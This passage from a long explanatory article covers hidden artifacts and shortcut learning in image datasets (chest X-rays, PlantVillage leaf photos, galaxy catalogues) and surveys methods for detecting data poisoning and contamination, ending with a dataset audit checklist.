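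The team then gave the original and edited images to four existing models, including two large foundation models. Adding one disease to an image changed the predictions for all the other diseases tested. In Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. These models may have learned that a patient with one serious finding often has others.

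Some of the increases may have been correct, because the edits did not always affect only the intended condition. For most other conditions, an enlarged heart appeared in 35 to 50 percent of the images meant to show them, and for fluid in the lungs it appeared in 92 percent. The test also measures whether the models use one disease as a shortcut for predicting another, so it cannot show whether they recognise hospitals.

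Cooke and colleagues trained a new network on real NIH images and edited versions of them. Its AUROC for pneumonia on NIH test images was 0.746, compared with 0.678 for an existing network trained only on NIH images. On a Spanish collection, the difference was smaller, at 0.675 compared with 0.664. The new network relied much less on unrelated findings, but it tended to make the opposite mistake and underestimate one disease when another was present, because each edited training image had only one disease added.

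## Leaf photographs and galaxy images: faint artifacts in scientific collections

The X-ray networks could use differences between hospitals because researchers had combined images from several sources. Artifacts can also predict the label when a single project made the whole collection by one procedure. PlantVillage, the most studied collection of plant disease photographs, contains 54,305 pictures of single leaves on plain grey or black paper. Each of its 38 classes is a crop with a particular disease or a healthy crop. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) reports that most published models classify more than 98 percent of the pictures correctly.

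### Eight pixels from the edge

Noyan kept only eight of the 65,536 pixels in each picture, the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was trained on four fifths of these reduced pictures and classified 49.0 percent of the rest correctly. Random guessing among the 38 classes would be right 2.6 percent of the time, and always choosing the largest class, orange leaves with citrus greening, would be right 10.1 percent.

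As a control, Noyan repeated the test on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where random guessing gives 10 percent accuracy. The forest reached 11.7 percent, about the accuracy of always predicting "1", the most common digit. This shows that the method does not produce high accuracy when the pixels carry no information about the class. The control is easy to pass, though, because the edge pixels in MNIST are almost always pure black.

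Noyan regards the eight pixels as carrying no information about disease, and attributes the 49.0 percent mainly to the conditions in which the pictures were taken. That is probably right, but the forest may have recognised the backgrounds of particular leaves as well as conditions shared by a whole class. Hughes and Salathé (2015), in *An open access repository of images on plant health*, report that the photographers typically took four to seven pictures of each leaf, and Noyan divided the pictures at random. If a leaf has five pictures, one in the test set has a 99.8 percent chance of having at least one companion in the training set.

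Some of the eight pixels may also show leaf. Corn and squash leaves were too large to fit in the frame at close range, so the photographers photographed sections of them. These two crops make up about a tenth of the collection. The camera was also in automatic mode and may have set the exposure partly by the leaf, in which case a pale leaf would make the paper around it look darker in the photograph.

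### How shooting conditions came to differ by class

Two technicians took most of the pictures at agricultural research stations in the United States. They went to field trials where a crop had one disease, picked leaves and photographed them outdoors on a sheet of paper. Hughes and Salathé wanted the collection to suit growers with smartphones, so the technicians worked in both strong sun and cloud.

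A network can still learn a shortcut despite this variety. Each trial contained one disease, so many pictures of one class shared whatever stayed the same during a visit, such as the weather or the sheet of paper. If the technicians photographed early blight on a cloudy morning and late blight on a sunny afternoon, a network could tell the two diseases apart by the light. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) noted very strong colour casts in some parts of the collection.

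Noyan advises identifying such conditions before taking any pictures, then holding them constant or randomising them. The technicians could, for example, have brought leaves from several trials to one place each day and photographed them in random order.

A network can also score well on PlantVillage by recognising the crop. All the orange and squash leaves are diseased, and all the blueberry, raspberry and soybean leaves are healthy. For these five crops, which account for 26 percent of the pictures, the crop alone determines the class.

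### Why removing the background fails

Mohanty and colleagues suspected in 2016 that networks might be learning from the way the pictures were taken. They made a second version of the collection, using a program to cut out the leaves and correct the colour casts. Their best network was 99.35 percent accurate on the original pictures and less than one percentage point worse on the second version, so the background seemed to matter little.

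But the light that falls on the paper also falls on the leaf. Suppose one day's light is 10 percent redder than another's and the camera does not correct for it. The paper's red value rises from 100 to 110, and the leaf's from 60 to 66. Cutting the paper out of the image removes the clearest record of the light, but the leaf still differs by 10 percent, and a network can estimate that difference from thousands of leaf pixels. Focus, sensor noise and compression also affect the leaf.

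Noyan tested this with a single number per picture, a measure of its blur.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight edge pixels | 49.0% |
| Blur of the whole picture | 11.7% |
| Blur of the leaf, background removed | 10.0% |
| Blur of the background alone | 10.8% |
| Nothing: always the largest class | 10.1% |
| Nothing: random choice | 2.6% |

Noyan compares the blur results with 2.6 percent and concludes that removing the background does not remove the bias. Compared with always choosing the largest class, they look like nothing at all. The right comparison probably lies in between. A random forest with standard settings and only one number to go on will mostly give a test picture the label of the training picture with the closest value. If blur had no connection with the class, this would be right with probability

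Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of the collection in class i. For the published class sizes this is about 4.7 percent. So blur probably does contain some information about the class, even in the leaf alone, although repeated pictures of the same leaf may account for part of it. The argument about light is sound, but the blur test is thin support for it.

### The fall from 99 to 31 percent

Mohanty and colleagues also collected two small sets of photographs from trusted online sources, such as agricultural advisory services. The highest accuracy was 31.40 percent on the first set, which had 121 pictures, and 31.69 percent on the second, which had 119. The network that did best on the first set was trained on photographs of leaves with the background removed, so removing the background did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

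With so few pictures, each figure is uncertain by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The online photographs also differed from PlantVillage in many ways, and some of the drop in accuracy would have occurred even without artifacts in the collection. The networks had also learned something about disease. When Mohanty and colleagues gave the network the crop's identity, it classified 47.8 percent of the pictures in the first set correctly, compared with 22.5 percent for guessing.

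Researchers disagree about how to address the fall in accuracy. Mohanty and colleagues expected that more, and more varied, pictures would be enough to raise accuracy substantially. Noyan replies that if the cause is a bias in how the pictures were collected, adding more may not help and can even make the problem worse. For example, one well-known extension of PlantVillage has 58 classes, of which 28 contain only laboratory pictures, 18 contain only field pictures and 12 contain both. A network that can distinguish laboratory pictures from field pictures can therefore rule out many of the classes without using any information about symptoms.

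### Do trained networks use the background?

Noyan's test does not show that a network trained on whole pictures relies on the background. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, tested a network on a smaller version of PlantVillage, with 20,638 pictures of tomato, potato and pepper leaves in 15 classes. In the last stage of training, they used equal numbers of original pictures, leaves without a background and leaves on random backgrounds to discourage the network from using the background.

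The network classified 98.97 percent of the original test pictures correctly, 96.62 percent of the leaves alone and 23.58 percent of the backgrounds alone. Random guessing would give 6.7 percent, and always choosing the largest class would give 15.5 percent. Molhi and colleagues point out that the shape of the removed leaf may still have been visible in the backgrounds, which would help the network recognise the crop.

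They summarise the result as (98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97 = 0.762, and conclude that about 76 percent of the network's performance comes from the leaf. Accuracies cannot be divided up like this, since the network scored 96.62 percent on the leaf alone. That 96.62 percent does not prove that the network recognises disease, because the cut-out leaves still show the lighting from the day they were photographed. These scores also come from a network trained to disregard backgrounds, so they are a poor guide to the many PlantVillage models that had no such training.

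Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, tested networks with ordinary training on eight plant collections by showing them squares of 20 by 20 pixels from the corners and centre of the test pictures. On PlantVillage, also with 15 classes, average accuracy was 12.9 percent. This is above random guessing but below the accuracy of always guessing the largest class in the version that Molhi and colleagues used. The low score does not rule out that the networks relied on artifacts, because the researchers had to enlarge the squares about elevenfold to fit most of the networks, which makes the squares look very unlike the training pictures.

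Other collections gave much higher figures, some of them misleading. On DeepWeeds, a collection of Australian weed pictures in nine classes, the networks scored 51.7 percent on the squares. When Dalal and colleagues tested them on equal numbers of pictures from each class, the score dropped to about chance, so the networks had mostly been predicting the common classes. On OpenSprayer, which has two classes, they scored 70.2 percent and stayed clearly above 50 percent after the same correction.

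### The same galaxies, two different counts

A plant pathologist or a laboratory can check the diagnosis of a leaf. Astronomers often have no such check, because they use networks to classify galaxies that nobody has looked at. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025), which describes a catalogue from the Euclid space telescope, argues that a month of work by volunteers is enough to train networks for a catalogue of about 100 million galaxies. It also warns that deep learning does not remove the limits of judging galaxies by eye, and "only makes them scale".

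Dhar and Shamir (2022), in *Systematic biases when using deep neural networks for annotating large catalogs*, trained networks on galaxies from different parts of the sky to separate spiral galaxies from elliptical ones, which have no arms. When the networks were given the same 16,000 galaxies, one classified 7,394 (46.2 percent) as spiral and another classified 7,843 (49.0 percent) as spiral. Because the galaxies were the same, the difference of 449 must come from the networks.

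The gap between two differently trained networks was larger in a test on 6,000 galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. One network classified 3,265 galaxies (54.4 percent) as spirals, and the other classified 2,572 (42.9 percent). Dhar and Shamir also applied a single network to two regions of the sky, and it classified 7,857 galaxies as spirals in one region and 8,144 in the other. This comparison is harder to interpret because the two regions contain different galaxies and might really differ.

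A galaxy's position in the sky could affect its picture in several ways. Foreground stars and dust are denser in some directions, and the air above a telescope varies from night to night. A network that has learned the typical background of one region may give different results for another.

### How a catalogue could produce a false discovery

Cosmologists generally assume that the universe looks much the same in every direction on the largest scales, so a lasting difference between two halves of the sky would be an important discovery. Imagine that both halves contain exactly the same mix of galaxies, but one network classifies the first half and another network the second. Suppose that they call 46.2 and 49.0 percent of the galaxies spiral, as in the experiment. With n galaxies in each half, the difference measured in standard deviations is

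z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p) / n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average. For 16,000 galaxies in each half, z is about 5, which many physicists would accept as a discovery. For a million, it is about 40. The random error shrinks as the survey grows, while the bias stays the same, so a larger survey makes the false pattern look more certain.

Using one network for the whole sky would not remove the danger if its output depends on the background, because the background varies across the sky. High accuracy would not remove it either. Two networks that are each 98.6 percent accurate can differ by 2.8 percentage points in the share of galaxies they classify as spirals, if one only misses spirals and the other only misclassifies other galaxies as spirals.

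An accuracy of 98.6 percent would be excellent for diagnosing leaves. But the artifacts in PlantVillage make models look better than they are, which researchers discover when they test the models on other photographs. In a galaxy catalogue, the artifact can look like the pattern researchers are searching for. They may publish it as a fact about the universe, and others who use the same catalogue will find it too.

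The evidence that this happens through sky position is still limited. Dhar and Shamir used a small network and trained their baseline only once. Two networks trained on the same galaxies from different random weights would also disagree somewhat, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to position. A program labelled the training galaxies, and if its errors varied across the sky, the gap could come from the networks learning those errors rather than the background. No other group seems to have repeated the experiment.

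### Spiral arms that wind the wrong way

There is better independent evidence that a bias in labels can enter an astronomical catalogue. In Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classified galaxies online, more spirals seemed to wind like the letter S than like the letter Z, although both directions should be equally likely from a random position in space. *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding* (2016) attributes the excess to the choice of which galaxies counted as spirals, not to the reading of their direction. Volunteers were apparently a little more likely to notice spiral arms that wound like an S.

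*Galaxy Spin Classification I* (2022) reports that the excess was about 7 standard deviations. Its remedy is a network built so that mirroring a picture exactly swaps the two answers:

P(S | picture) = P(Z | mirrored picture).

Such a network cannot favour either direction, even if trained on biased labels, but it would still detect a real excess in the sky. With this network, the difference fell below 1.8 standard deviations, which is compatible with chance. *Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning* (2023) found that ordinary networks trained on biased galaxy labels pass the bias on to their predictions. The mirror method does not work for sky position, because no simple operation turns the background of one region into that of another.

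Shamir has also reported that galaxy spin directions are unevenly distributed across the sky. In *Large-scale asymmetry in galaxy spin directions* (2022), he cites the bias he found with Dhar as a reason to avoid neural networks and existing catalogues, and instead counts spin directions with a symmetric algorithm. *The distribution of galaxy rotation in JWST Advanced Deep Extragalactic Survey* (2025) reports a stronger asymmetry in James Webb Space Telescope images and suggests that either the structure of the early universe or the physics of galaxy rotation could explain it.

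Other astronomers dispute the asymmetry. *No evidence for anisotropy in galaxy spin directions* (2024) reanalysed the public catalogues and found no asymmetry. Stiskalek and Desmond (2024), in *Symmetry in Hyper Suprime-Cam galaxy spin directions*, examined a catalogue in which Shamir had reported an excess in one direction of the sky, and found decisive evidence that direction makes no difference. The dispute is mainly about statistics. The reanalysis of the public catalogues assumed the spin labels were correct, so it does not test whether a classifier's errors vary across the sky.

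## Tests for contamination that nobody knows is there

Noyan suspected the paper behind the leaves as a source of contamination, and Dhar and Shamir suspected the galaxies' position in the sky. Someone who downloads a dataset without knowing its history doesn't know what to suspect. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that nobody can tell from the images alone whether an attacker or an accident produced a pattern. But people who train on the images mainly need to know whether they contain one.

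Security researchers usually search for a small number of bad examples, while experimental scientists more often check whether they can predict the answer from something that should contain no information about it.

### Searching for a small group that stands apart

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poisoned pictures in the feature space of a network trained on the suspect data:

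1. Train a network on the whole collection, including any poisons.
2. For each class, compute the features of every picture and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring pictures from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons expected, and train a new network.

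Suppose that poisons make up a share s of a class, and that their average features differ from those of the clean pictures by Δ. They then add s(1 − s)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line between the two averages. The researchers prove that the direction of greatest variance separates the groups almost completely if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / s,

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. If s is 5 percent, the averages must lie about 11σ apart, and if s is 1 percent, about 24σ. Rarer poisons therefore have to stand out more, although the method can also work when the condition fails.

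On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures, each with a small mark, to one class. With 500, the networks gave the attacker's answer for at least about 90 percent of marked test pictures. After one round of cleaning, that rate usually fell to about the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the least successful of the main tests, 57 of 250 poisoned pictures remained, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74.2 to 2.0 percent. The method failed when applied to raw pixels, probably because only the trained network amplifies the mark.

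The method also removes clean pictures. To guard against 500 poisoned pictures in an unknown class, it removes 750 pictures from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. This totals 7,500 pictures, or 15 percent of the training set, and at least 7,000 of them are clean.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) instead splits the features of each class into two groups. On MNIST, with 10 percent of each class poisoned, this correctly sorted 99.97 percent of the pictures into clean and poisoned. The same procedure on raw pixels sorted 58.6 percent correctly.

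The procedure always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether the split indicates contamination. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, at worst 30 to 70, so a group with only 15 percent of the class is suspicious. An artifact on 40 percent of a class would produce a split that looks ordinary. A score for how well the groups separate was also unreliable, since it was as high as 0.11 for clean classes and as low as 0.09 for poisoned ones.

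Chen and colleagues got the best results by training a new network without one of the groups and then using it to classify that group. If the network assigns most of the pictures to another class, their labels were probably false. This check can't expose an artifact on correctly labelled pictures, because the new network would still classify a dog photographed with an unusual camera as a dog. They also suggest averaging the pictures in each group or viewing them side by side, which is simpler and may be more useful here because it could reveal that the groups came from different cameras.

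False alarms are also a problem. When Tao and colleagues applied activation clustering to normally trained models, the scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets containing pictures with triggers, and many clean sets scored higher.

Neither method can find an artifact that affects every picture in a class equally. There is no second group to find, and step 2 of the spectral method subtracts the artifact together with the class average.

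### Attackers who know the filters

Both methods assume that poisons form a separate group. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed this for many existing attacks, then designed attacks whose poisons mix with clean pictures in feature space. The backdoor still worked, and accuracy on clean pictures hardly fell.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks that evaded five common types of filter on text data. Adding 3 percent poisoned examples raised a spam detector's error rate from 3 to 24 percent and a film-review classifier's from 12 to 29 percent. Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, failed against the same defences. The new ones succeeded because the attacker coordinated the poisoned examples so that each looked normal beside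 the others.

Koh and colleagues note that filters for unusual examples are better suited to anomalies that arise independently, for instance from natural noise. Camera and scanner artifacts are accidental but not independent, because one scanner can leave the same mark on thousands of pictures. For filtering purposes, they may resemble a coordinated attack more than noise.

### Cleaning with 22 verified examples

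A few examples of known status can make filtering much more precise. The SAGE method of Han and colleagues uses two verified clean pictures from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two confirmed poisons. It compares every other training picture x with these 22 pictures vⱼ, using a network trained on a separate collection, and computes

score(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(τ · similarity(x, vⱼ)).

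Here gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean picture, and τ sets how heavily the closest pictures count. The method removes x if its score is at least 0.5. A picture equally similar to all 22 pictures would score 2/22, or about 0.09, so the method removes a picture only if it resembles the two poisons much more than the clean pictures.

The method found on average at least 480 of 500 poisons in attacks on a single chosen picture, while removing no more than 2 percent of the training set. Between 35 and 51 percent of the removed pictures were clean. The attacks then succeeded at most 5 percent of the time. SAGE lowered the success rate of four backdoor attacks with correct labels from 90–94 percent to 13–46 percent. Activation clustering lowered it to 4 percent for one of them but left the other three at 89–94 percent.

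The clean examples should cover all the classes. When Han and colleagues drew them at random, the method removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures instead of 180 to 220. On TinyImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisons. The method also needs at least one confirmed poison to start, which is hard to get when nobody knows that the data are contaminated.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its training examples

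Data attribution starts from a model's answer and estimates which training examples contributed to it. The direct way is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the answers, but this would take 50,000 training runs for CIFAR-10. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang used to attack the dog and fish network, estimate the result without retraining. Removing the training example z changes the loss on a test picture t by about

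(1/n) g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_z,

where n is the number of training examples and g_t and g_z are the gradients of the loss on the two pictures. H is the table of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. To explain a wrong answer, one computes g_t as if that answer were the correct label. A large positive result then means that z supports the mistake. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is only roughly true of deep networks.

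The method needs an error to trace. Tran and colleagues point out that influence functions might detect attacks that reduce overall accuracy, but do not directly apply to backdoors, which cause no errors on ordinary test pictures. A shortcut that also works on the test set causes no errors there either. If the model makes a mistake on pictures from another hospital, the investigator can start by tracing that mistake.

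Even then, the cause may be spread across too many examples for any one to matter, as Khaddaj and colleagues found with about 1,250 poisoned examples. Adding up the estimates for all the pictures from one camera could reveal their combined effect, but only if somebody recorded which camera took each one.

### Guarantees from a vote

A certified defence guarantees that a limited amount of contamination can't change a particular answer, without searching for the contamination. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such a guarantee by splitting the training set into k parts, training a separate model on each and letting the models vote. Each example's content alone determines its part, so adding or deleting one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

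If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer survives

⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the runner-up would win a tie, one first subtracts 1 from the difference. Suppose that 1,000 models vote 700 to 200, with the other 100 votes spread over other classes. An attacker does best by moving votes from the winner to the runner-up. After 249 changes the vote is 451 to 449, and after 250 it is 450 to 450. The answer therefore survives 250 changes, or 249 if the runner-up wins ties. Altering an existing picture counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the guarantee covers about half as many altered pictures.

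The drawback is that each model trains on very little data. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, the vote was 70.16 percent accurate, and half the test pictures were classified correctly with a guarantee against at least nine changes. With 1,000 parts, accuracy fell to 44.52 percent. The individual models were then right only 23.2 percent of the time, so 700 votes for the correct class would be rare. MNIST is much easier, and 1,200 parts gave 95.85 percent accuracy and a median guarantee of 448 changes.

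Such guarantees reveal little about an artifact that every example carries, because they measure the stability of an answer, not its correctness. Suppose each of 50,000 pictures bears a faint mark that predicts its class. Every part of the data contains these marks, so all 1,000 models can learn the shortcut and may vote unanimously on a new picture with such a mark. The guarantee then reaches its maximum of 500 changes, but removing the artifact would mean altering all 50,000 pictures. A strong shortcut can even increase the guarantee by making the models agree.

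The usual calculation of a guarantee assumes that one changed label can flip a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, make some guarantees more precise by calculating how many changed labels each model can withstand. If ten models vote 7 to 3 and the winner keeps ties, an attacker has to flip three votes, so the usual guarantee covers two changed labels. If each flip takes at least 30 changed labels, three flips take at least 90, so the guarantee rises to 89.

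With this calculation, ten parts withstood up to 26.5 percent more changed labels at the median on CIFAR-10 than 1,000 parts did with the usual one. The main results apply to idealised, infinitely wide networks and only to changed labels, so they do not cover a scanner that alters correctly labelled pictures. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the voting method to networks of linked records, where the examples are not independent.

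In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) put the attack, the training and the test into a single optimisation problem whose solution is the worst possible attack on that training run. They solved it only for linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. In a test with changed labels, the program proved within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. With more changes, it still gave a valid limit on the damage.

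### Training without the real signal

An experimenter can remove the object of study from every picture, train a model on what remains, and test it on held-out pictures. If the model still predicts the label, the remaining pixels contain information about the label that they probably shouldn't. Noyan ran this test on leaf photographs, using eight pixels from each.

The model should beat the accuracy of always choosing the largest class, and all pictures of one leaf or patient should be in the same set, either training or test. The test set must also be large enough to distinguish a real advantage from chance. For two equally common classes and n independent test pictures, chance alone moves accuracy by up to about 1/√n in most tests. This is 2.2 percentage points for 2,000 pictures, and detecting an advantage of one point takes about 10,000 pictures.

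As with the leaves, a positive result shows only that a shortcut is available, and traces of the object can cause a false alarm. A negative result applies only to the part of the picture that the experimenter kept, and only if the chosen model can detect the artifact.

### Predicting the source

A source is risky if it both correlates with the label and can be recognised by a classifier from the pictures or from a network's features, as in the compression experiments described earlier. A table of sources and labels can show the correlation.

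If one hospital treats most of the cancer patients, a network that detects cancer will also be able to guess the hospital. It is therefore better to compare pictures with the same label. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, express this as

I(E; A | Y) > 0,

where E is a picture's features, A the suspected attribute and Y the label. The condition means that the features reveal something about the attribute even when the label is known. It requires a record of the attribute for each picture, so the test cannot find a source that nobody listed.

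Cajas and colleagues' software combines many detectors, and they tested 12 of them on artificial features with and without a planted signal. Three raised an alarm every time, even without a signal. Five of the 12 raised an alarm at a signal of 0.2 standard deviations, and eight did at 0.8 or more. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree removed the false alarms but missed the weakest signal. On chest X-rays, linear classifiers detected sex but not race, which other detectors flagged. A negative result from one simple classifier is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

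False alarms also become more likely when many suspects are tested. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the permitted rate for each test by the number of tests lowers that chance to about 5 percent.

### Holding out sources and planting artifacts

Holding out whole sources, as in preserved-site cross-validation, requires a record of where each picture came from, but testers do not need to know how the sources differ. As the hospital studies showed, accuracy can fall for reasons other than an artifact, and an artifact common to all the sources causes no fall. With five hospitals there are only five such tests, so one unusual hospital can dominate the average.

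When one of these tests finds nothing, the experimenter still doesn't know how sensitive it is. To measure this, the experimenter can add a known artifact to a copy of the data and repeat the test, weakening the artifact until the test misses it. Howard and colleagues did something similar with an artificial stain. Such a measurement might show that the test would have caught a tint of three brightness steps on 60 percent of one class and 40 percent of the other. It would be little evidence of sensitivity to other kinds of artifacts, so a test that finds tints may still miss compression.

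### Preventing a correlation during collection

Randomising the order of collection protects against sources of contamination that nobody has thought of. Suppose a laboratory has 200 healthy and 200 diseased samples and two scanners. If each scanner handles one group, the scanner predicts the diagnosis perfectly. If the laboratory instead assigns half of all the samples to each scanner at random, the share of healthy samples that go to a given scanner will typically differ from the share of diseased samples by about 5 percentage points. A model that recognises only the scanner would then be right about 52 or 53 percent of the time. The random order also weakens any link between the diagnosis and the weather, the technician or the age of the stain.

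Randomisation can't fix data that has already been collected, and it can't separate artifacts from disease if the disease changes the procedure. For example, patients too ill to stand will still have different X-rays.

Hashes and provenance records make later tests possible. Hashes can reveal changed files and exact duplicates in the training and test data. A provenance record should state each picture's source, date, equipment and processing, because many of the tests above need this information. People also discover artifacts after a collection is published, so ordinary reviews soon become outdated. *In the Picture* (2025) therefore proposes a continuously updated review that links public medical image collections to biases, shortcuts and extra annotations found later.

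### How often researchers miss basic checks

Data leakage occurs when information that a model should not have improves its test score, for example when photographs of the same leaf are in both the training and the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its latest update in May 2024.

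Many of the mistakes were elementary, such as having no separate test set or processing the training and test data together. Reviewers found problems in 156 of 171 papers on law, 22 of 30 on computer security, and 39 of 50 and 16 of 62 in two reviews of radiology. These figures don't give a rate for science as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* still suggests that the total is a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers sampled.

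Only some of these cases involve artifacts, but they suggest that subtler checks are often missing too. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form on which researchers argue, point by point, that their results are free of leakage. They tried it on four papers about predicting civil wars. The papers contained errors that nobody could have found by reading them, and after correction the complex models did no better than a decades-old statistical method. Others can verify the answers on such a form only if they can rerun the analysis.

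### An audit of an existing collection

These methods could be combined as follows, starting with the cheapest:

1. Compare file hashes, formats, sizes and compression settings, and remove duplicates.
2. Tabulate every recorded source and setting against the label.
3. Train a model on pictures without the object, and another to predict the source among pictures with the same label.
4. Plant weak artifacts in a copy of the data and repeat step 3 to find out what it would have missed.
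5. Hold out whole sources and compare the accuracy with that of a random split.
6. Look for small groups in feature space and inspect them by eye before removing anything.
7. Trace any unexplained errors to training examples and their sources.

| Test | Contamination it detects | What must be suspected in advance | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | A small, distinct group within a class | The largest likely number of poisons | Two training runs and many clean pictures | Always removes some pictures, even from clean classes |
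| Activation clustering | A distinct minority within a class, especially with false labels | That under half the class is affected | One training run, more to check the groups | Natural subgroups |
| Cleaning from verified examples | Poisons similar to confirmed ones | At least one confirmed poison | Expert inspection of a few dozen pictures | 35–51% of removals in the main CIFAR-10 tests |
| Data attribution | Examples behind a known error | An error to explain | High for large models | Helpful, harmless examples can also rank highly |
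| Vote of separate models | None; it limits the effect of a few changes | The number of changes to withstand | Many models and lower accuracy | None, as it raises no alarms |
| Training without the real signal | Artifacts outside the object | Which part of the picture is the real signal | One small training run | Traces of the object or repeated pictures |
| Predicting the source | Marks that identify a recorded source | A list of possible sources | One small training run per source type | Real differences between sources; many tests at once |
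| Holding out whole sources | Shortcuts that fail elsewhere | Only how to group the pictures by source | Several training runs | Different patients or harder cases |
| Planting a known artifact | None; it measures another test's sensitivity | The kind of artifact to imitate | Repeated runs of that test | Shows how often that test reacts to clean data, if some copies have no artifact |
| Randomised collection | None; it prevents accidental correlations | Nothing specific | Planning and extra handling before collection | None |
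| Hashes and provenance records | Changed files, exact duplicates and missing history | Nothing specific | Low if kept from the start | Harmless resizing or re-encoding |
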